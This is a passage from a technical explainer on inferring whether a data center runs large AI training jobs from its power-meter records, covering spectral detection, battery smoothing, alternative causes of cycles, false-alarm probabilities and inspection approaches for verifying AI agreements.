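Kimpson and colleagues found one real example, on a single A100. Its power-management system produced a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the workload varied. This should matter much less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips have unrelated timing. Even if each produced a 120 W swing, the largest they simulated, 100,000 of them would typically add up to about 38 kW, compared with the example job's 30 MW.

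Cycles can also come from outside the facility. The voltage dips near one of Dominion's data centers recurred once a second, a frequency in the middle of the search band. Server power supplies keep their power nearly constant during a small dip by drawing more current, so a sensor that measured only current could record a 1 Hz cycle that the computing did not cause. A meter that measures both voltage and current would largely avoid this error.

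Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies produced by their own instruments and discard signals that match them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each facility. But an entry as broad as 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, added because of the A100's controller, would also exclude the 0.40 Hz cycle in Dominion's records.

### The closest evidence from real facilities

Dominion's records come closest to a test on measured data. The first study, by Mishra and colleagues, did not say what the data center was computing. A November 2026 follow-up by Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, described the same 100 MW facility as an AI training load. It does not explain how the researchers know this, but they work for the utility that supplies the site.

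The follow-up divides a synchrophasor record into periods within which the spectrum stays similar. The program computes the spectrum of each 60-second frame, reduces the spectra to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, and detects when those numbers change. In a three-hour record from July 2025, it found ten boundaries, which marked the start and end of five bursts of activity at 1 to 7 Hz. Over longer periods, the facility's spectrum could change completely every few days.

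These results support part of the case for the tracker, because they show that a facility described as doing AI training can produce lasting spectral lines at a grid-side instrument. The first study also found that the lines sometimes drift. Sudden changes in frequency should not be a serious problem, since a jump from 0.7 to 0.4 Hz crosses about five bins and would lower a five-minute score by only 0.14. But the follow-up includes no attempt to distinguish training from inference, so it provides no detection or false-alarm rate.

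Another detector from 2026 also lacks a field test. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) look for a training job spread across several sites by checking whether their loads move together. Their index is the share of the total variation that a single shared pattern can explain. For N substations with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is

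index = [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

With three substations, the index is 0.33 if their loads are uncorrelated, 0.67 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The method uses one reading per second, which is too few to detect a 1 Hz cycle, so it looks for episodes of 10 to 30 seconds instead.

The researchers tested the index on a simulated grid with three AI data centers. They also describe GPU communication as a spike in power, whereas most measurements show a drop. The index would still respond to a drop, because it depends on whether loads move together, not on whether they rise or fall. For the same reason, it could respond to any other event that affects several sites at once.

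A useful next step would be to run the Viterbi tracker on Dominion's record and on a similar record from a facility known to do only inference. Each day would provide 288 five-minute windows. Researchers could also replace the invented inference load with measured power from *LLM-PowerTrace* or from the public H100 recordings by Vercellino and colleagues, summing thousands of traces with unrelated timing. That would test the inference model, but not the effect of a real building's electrical equipment. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a training job on many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware.

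## Judging a load curve from a mixed or smoothed facility

Researchers have tested training detectors on single chips and simulated facilities. A real site may run training, inference and other work behind one meter, with a battery in between. An analyst who has to judge such a site can work through seven steps:

1. Fix the question.
2. Establish what the facility declares.
3. Check the meter and its location.
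4. Find out what smoothing equipment the site has.
5. Look for a regular cycle.
6. Rule out other causes.
7. State a conclusion with its uncertainty.

The checks on the meter and the smoothing come before the search for a cycle because a flat curve is evidence against training only if the meter could have recorded one.

### The question and the declaration

A power record can show fairly directly whether thousands of chips are working in step. The amount of power a site draws is, on its own, much weaker evidence of whether the site does AI work at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a steady 10 MW load could equally be a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill or a large hospital. It also cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

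A power record is also a poor measure of how much computation a site has done, because the energy per operation varies widely. In measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a power record could not rule out undeclared computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (They count capacity in the number format the operator declared, and other formats can run faster, so the figure can exceed 100%.) The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector had much more information, including the results of re-running the declared work under known operating conditions.

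An analyst can compare the curve with the operator's declaration, which should cover the number and type of chips, the work that each group of chips does, and the largest synchronized job. Suppose an operator declares that its site runs inference and fine-tuning, with at most 2,000 chips per fine-tuning job. If a chip and its share of other equipment can draw anywhere from 200 to 1,000 W, the power draw of one fine-tuning job can swing by at most 1.6 MW. The amplitude of a square wave's component at its fundamental frequency is at most 2/π times the swing, so the job's spectral line can have an amplitude of at most 1.0 MW.

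The example job's 17 MW line would require at least 33,000 such chips working in step (17 MW ÷ (0.8 kW × 2/π)). A line's amplitude therefore sets a minimum on the number of synchronized chips, but does not show what they are computing.

Declared mining is easier to check, because miners can prove their work. A miner hashes variants of a message until a result meets a strict condition, such as starting with many zeros. Anyone can verify the result instantly, and the rate at which a site finds such results shows roughly how fast it hashes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this to confirm that chips declared as mining really are. For example, 100 MW of machines that draw 20 kW per petahash per second should compute 5,000 petahashes per second. If the results account for only 4,000, the other 20 MW has some other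 use, such as cooling or undeclared work.

### The meter and the smoothing equipment

A meter that takes at least five readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, can record the cadence of most large jobs. It also has to cover the right load. A substation meter may include homes and other businesses, while a site with its own generators may use power that the grid meter never records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors may have to look for backup generators and cables that bypass the meter. They add that a few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but measuring every chip precisely may require changing the servers.

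Running a known load is the best way to check the whole path from chip to meter. If the operator runs a test job on 5,000 chips with the example job's timing, the meter should record a line of about 0.85 MW at 1 Hz. If the line is missing, either something between the chips and the meter is removing it or the background is too strong for it to show.

A power floor raises the chips' minimum draw, which shrinks the swing at every meter. With a 90 MW floor, the example job's swing falls from 30 to 10 MW. Storage leaves the chips' swing unchanged but smooths the power drawn from the grid, so a grid meter may record a flat load while a meter on the chip side of the storage still records the full 30 MW swing.

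Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the storage would also show the cycle, because storage can flatten the cycle only by charging and discharging in time with it. If the storage served only one job, this record would be cleaner than the one at the grid connection because no other work would be mixed in.

Where the meter should go depends on where the storage is. If the site uses a battery, a meter on the main switchboard may be enough. If the storage is in capacitors in the servers' power supplies, as in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, the analyst would need sensors inside the racks, between the supplies and the chips.

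Small capacitors cannot absorb the start or end of a job, so both still show in the load curve after smoothing has removed the cycle. If the example job ended at a site with a ramp limit of 20 MW per minute, the load would fall by 80 MW in a nearly straight line over four minutes. Such a line suggests that equipment is controlling the ramp, which is a reason to ask what has just stopped. It does not identify the work, because a mining site could ramp down in the same way.

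### Finding the example job in a 500 MW site

If the example job shares a 500 MW site with about 410 MW of inference, its 30 MW swing is only 6% of the load and might look like noise on a graph of total power. Whether it stands out depends on how much the inference load varies over the same few seconds.

Assume that the inference runs on 41,000 servers, each drawing 10 kW on average with a standard deviation of 4 kW. If they vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of 4 kW × √41,000, or 0.8 MW. The example job's cycle has a standard deviation of 14.3 MW, about 18 times as much. In general,

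ratio = (N × s) ÷ (σ × √M)

where N is the number of synchronized chips, s is the standard deviation of one chip's cycle, M is the number of independent servers, and σ is the standard deviation of one server's power. If the job and the rest of the site both grow tenfold, the ratio rises by a factor of √10, or 3.2. A job that takes up a fixed share of its site is therefore easier to find at a larger site.

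Searching by frequency further improves the odds of detection. The Viterbi tracker's 16-second frames divide the spectrum into bins 0.0625 Hz wide. If the inference noise is spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, each bin contains only 1.6% of its variance. The 1 Hz wave has a mean square of 17² ÷ 2, or 145 MW². A line has to be about 2.5 times as strong as the background in its bin to be detected, so the inference load would need a standard deviation of about 60 MW to hide the job. It would vary that much only if the power of the 41,000 servers rose and fell together in about seven large blocks, which ordinary requests should not cause.

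Under these assumptions, a meter that takes 20 readings a second, each with a random error of 0.5%, could pick out a line with an amplitude of at least about 0.5 MW. The smallest job that would stand out, if it had the example job's proportions, would draw about 3 MW and use about 3,000 chips. An irregular cadence would raise the minimum, as would any variation that the servers share.

At a large site, the number of small regular cycles is likely to be a harder problem than the noise. An analyst who cares only about large jobs should therefore also set a minimum amplitude in megawatts, so that permitted fine-tuning does not repeatedly trigger the detector.

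Simulation provides some support for this. Kimpson and colleagues tested their three classifiers on training that shared a meter with an equal amount of unrelated work, and all three classified every record as training. They did not test the tracker on a mixture like the 500 MW site.

If the site instead ran five copies of the example job at slightly different speeds, the spectrum would contain five lines. But jobs with cadences less than about 0.06 Hz apart would merge into one line, whose strength would rise and fall as the jobs drifted in and out of step. An analyst could then mistake several medium-sized jobs for one large one.

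A job can meet a grid limit and still be detectable. Southern Company's limit of 10 MW at a single low frequency is 20 times the 0.5 MW needed for detection at this site. A 90 MW floor would leave the example job with an amplitude of 5.7 MW, and storage that removed 90% of the cycle would leave 1.7 MW. Only storage that removed nearly all of the cycle would bring the amplitude below 0.5 MW.

Training is much harder to tell from inference in slower data, because inference demand also changes over minutes and hours. The fastest ramp in Wilkins and colleagues' simulated inference site was about 17% of its average load in 15 minutes, which would be about 70 MW when scaled to 410 MW. In 15-minute averages, the 80 MW drop at the end of the example job would therefore look much like an ordinary change in demand, although one-second readings would show it as a sudden step.

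### Other causes of a regular cycle

A line in the spectrum shows that equipment is working in a regular rhythm, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues write that inference might also produce a line when servers run only prefill under steady demand, or when they do bulk work such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions. Both kinds of work repeat similar passes through the model.

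| Possible cause | Typical frequency | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Power controllers on the chips | 0.31–0.45 Hz on one A100 | Should total only tens of kilowatts across 100,000 chips, since their timing is unrelated |
| Inference in equal batches | 0.1–0.4 Hz in the examples given earlier | The frequency should change with batch size and answer length |
| Prefill pool | Unknown | Should weaken when users send fewer requests |
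| Permitted fine-tuning | 0.3–0.7 Hz in Ko and Zhu's model | Compare the amplitude with the declared number of chips |
| Scientific computing | Below 0.1 Hz for the LSMS materials program | Job records |
| UPS controls | 10–15 Hz at a Dominion site | Continues when the computing work changes |
| Voltage dips on the grid | 1 Hz near a Dominion site | Neighboring customers' meters record the same dips |
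| Cooling equipment | Below 0.1 Hz | A separate meter on the cooling supply |
| Aliasing | Any | Sample at a different rate and see whether the line moves |

The aliasing check requires no knowledge of the site. At 0.8 readings a second, a 1 Hz cycle appears at 0.2 Hz, and at 0.7 readings a second it appears at 0.3 Hz. A real 0.2 Hz cycle appears at 0.2 Hz in both records.

Power data alone may not distinguish training from a scientific program that runs on thousands of GPUs with a similar rhythm. Baker and colleagues suggest classifying such work by its code, by how data move between the chips, or by the design of the cluster. The operator could also move the scientific program to chips that are not specialized for AI.

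A sudden drop in load that coincides with a voltage dip may mean the site has switched to backup power. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that a facility running on backup generators usually cannot reconnect for 20 to 30 minutes, because the generators have a minimum running time. A load that stays off the grid that long after a dip therefore suggests a transfer to generators. A drop of a few minutes at normal grid voltage is consistent with a job that failed and restarted.

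### How much one alarm is worth

At the tracker's 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a facility without a large training run would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day. Whether a particular alarm is likely to be true also depends on how common training is among the facilities the analyst monitors:

P(training, given an alarm) = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)a]

Here p is the share of facilities that are training, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The lowest detection rate in the simulations without concealment was 96%. If one facility in 100 is training, the probability is 0.0096 ÷ (0.0096 + 0.0099), or 49%. An inspector who checked one window at each of 1,000 such facilities would expect about 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones. The probability would fall to 9% if only one facility in 1,000 were training, and rise to 99% if half were.

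Repeated observation helps when the errors are independent. If one facility in 100 is a training facility, a second consecutive flagged window would raise the probability that the flagged facility is one from 49% to about 99%. A single alarm from the day-long test described earlier, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would give a probability of about 91%.

Observing a facility for longer does not rule out a harmless cause that is always present. If 100 of 10,000 facilities are training, and 1% of the other 9,900 contain a harmless machine that produces a training-like cycle, nearly 200 facilities will trigger repeated alarms over a month. About half of those will not be training. The only way to tell the two groups apart is to look for the cause of the cycle. Nobody has measured how many facilities contain such a machine, so any stated probability that a flagged facility is training depends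 partly on a guess.

If one facility in 100 is training, one window without an alarm lowers the probability that a given facility is training from 1% to 0.04%. But if storage hides the cycle at a quarter of the training sites, the probability falls only to about 0.28%. More windows without an alarm would hardly lower it further, because the storage would hide the cycle in those too.

### Two views of what power patterns can show

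Two reports on verifying AI agreements conclude, for different reasons, that power patterns alone are not enough. Scher and Thiergart consider how one state could check another. They expect that the inspected state could fool a classifier based on power and similar measurements at a modest cost. Even without deception, a classifier trained on the inspectors' own chips might fail on another country's hardware, software and models.

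Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors would confirm that the chips are running a permitted job and record its power pattern as it runs. After that, they would only need to check that the pattern stays close to the recording. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, but they are unsure how stable the patterns would be or how narrowly to define a type of work. Inspectors would also need access again whenever the work changed substantially. Kimpson found no earlier test of this idea with external sensors and tried it in the H200 experiment described earlier.

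Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. They estimate that a group of 128 GPUs has to exchange about 1.5 million times as much data per second for ordinary training as for inference. Methods designed for training over slow connections could reduce that ratio to about 150, by the same rough estimate. Even then, training and inference would differ far more in data exchange than in average power, since a busy inference server can draw as much power as a training server.

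Baker and colleagues call the distinction between training and inference "too coarse-grained" to fully achieve any of their verification goals. Most of the rules they consider concern particular models, data or uses, so knowing that a site is training does not establish whether it is following such a rule, even if the operator is honest and the classifier is perfect. The distinction may also become less meaningful, because developers increasingly use inference to produce training data.

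They still consider classification a valuable supplement. If a rule covered only model development, for instance, inspectors could use classification to estimate how much computing went into development and then examine only that part. They also want more detailed external measurements, combined with re-running some of the declared work, to account for how chips spend their time.

The second objection is more fundamental because better sensors would not remove it. The first matters less to a utility or domestic regulator whose operators have little reason to disguise their work. A power record from a suitable meter can still be strong evidence on the narrow question of whether a large synchronized job is running.

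### Stating the conclusion

A useful conclusion separates what the meter recorded from what the analyst infers. For the example job at the 500 MW site, the analyst could report that a 1 Hz cycle with an amplitude of 17 MW continued for a week, that at least 33,000 chips must have worked in step to produce it, and that the operator had declared no synchronized job on more than 2,000 chips. The analyst could then call a large training run the most likely explanation, list the excluded causes, and add that a scientific program with the same rhythm remains possible.

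When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification. An inspector could then investigate the facility more closely, ask for more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. Because a single alarm would often be false, requesting job records is a more reasonable first response than making an accusation.

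The table sets out what each type of data can support if the operator is not trying to mislead the analyst.

| Data | Training | Inference | Mining | Mixed cloud load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly energy | A steady load for weeks fits training, but also many factories | A daily and weekly pattern fits inference, but also ordinary cloud computing | Repeated cuts when power is expensive are good evidence | Total energy and daily pattern, not the mix of work |
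| Averages over 5–15 minutes | Starts, stops and long pauses, if one job dominates the site | Daily pattern and surges in demand | Flat stretches separated by steep cuts | Cannot reliably separate a job from a surge in demand |
| One reading every 1–5 seconds | Sudden steps; an apparent cycle may be an alias | Gradual changes at a large site | Sudden steps, which price data may explain | Large steps, but not their cause |
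| At least 5 readings a second, with no storage between chips and meter | A lasting cycle shows synchronized work, with training the likeliest cause after other checks | The absence of a cycle fits inference but does not prove it | Nearly constant power fits mining but does not prove it | Can reveal a large synchronized job, but not what the rest of the site is doing |
| The same rate, on the grid side of storage | A remaining cycle is still evidence; a missing one is not evidence against training | Hard to tell from smoothed training | Hard to tell from smoothed training | Daily pattern and slow ramps |
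| Current probe on a chip, with recordings of declared work | Detected as a departure from declared work in tests on one GPU | Can match the recordings if they cover enough days | Untested with this method; hashes are a better check | Would need probes on many chips and recordings of every kind of work |
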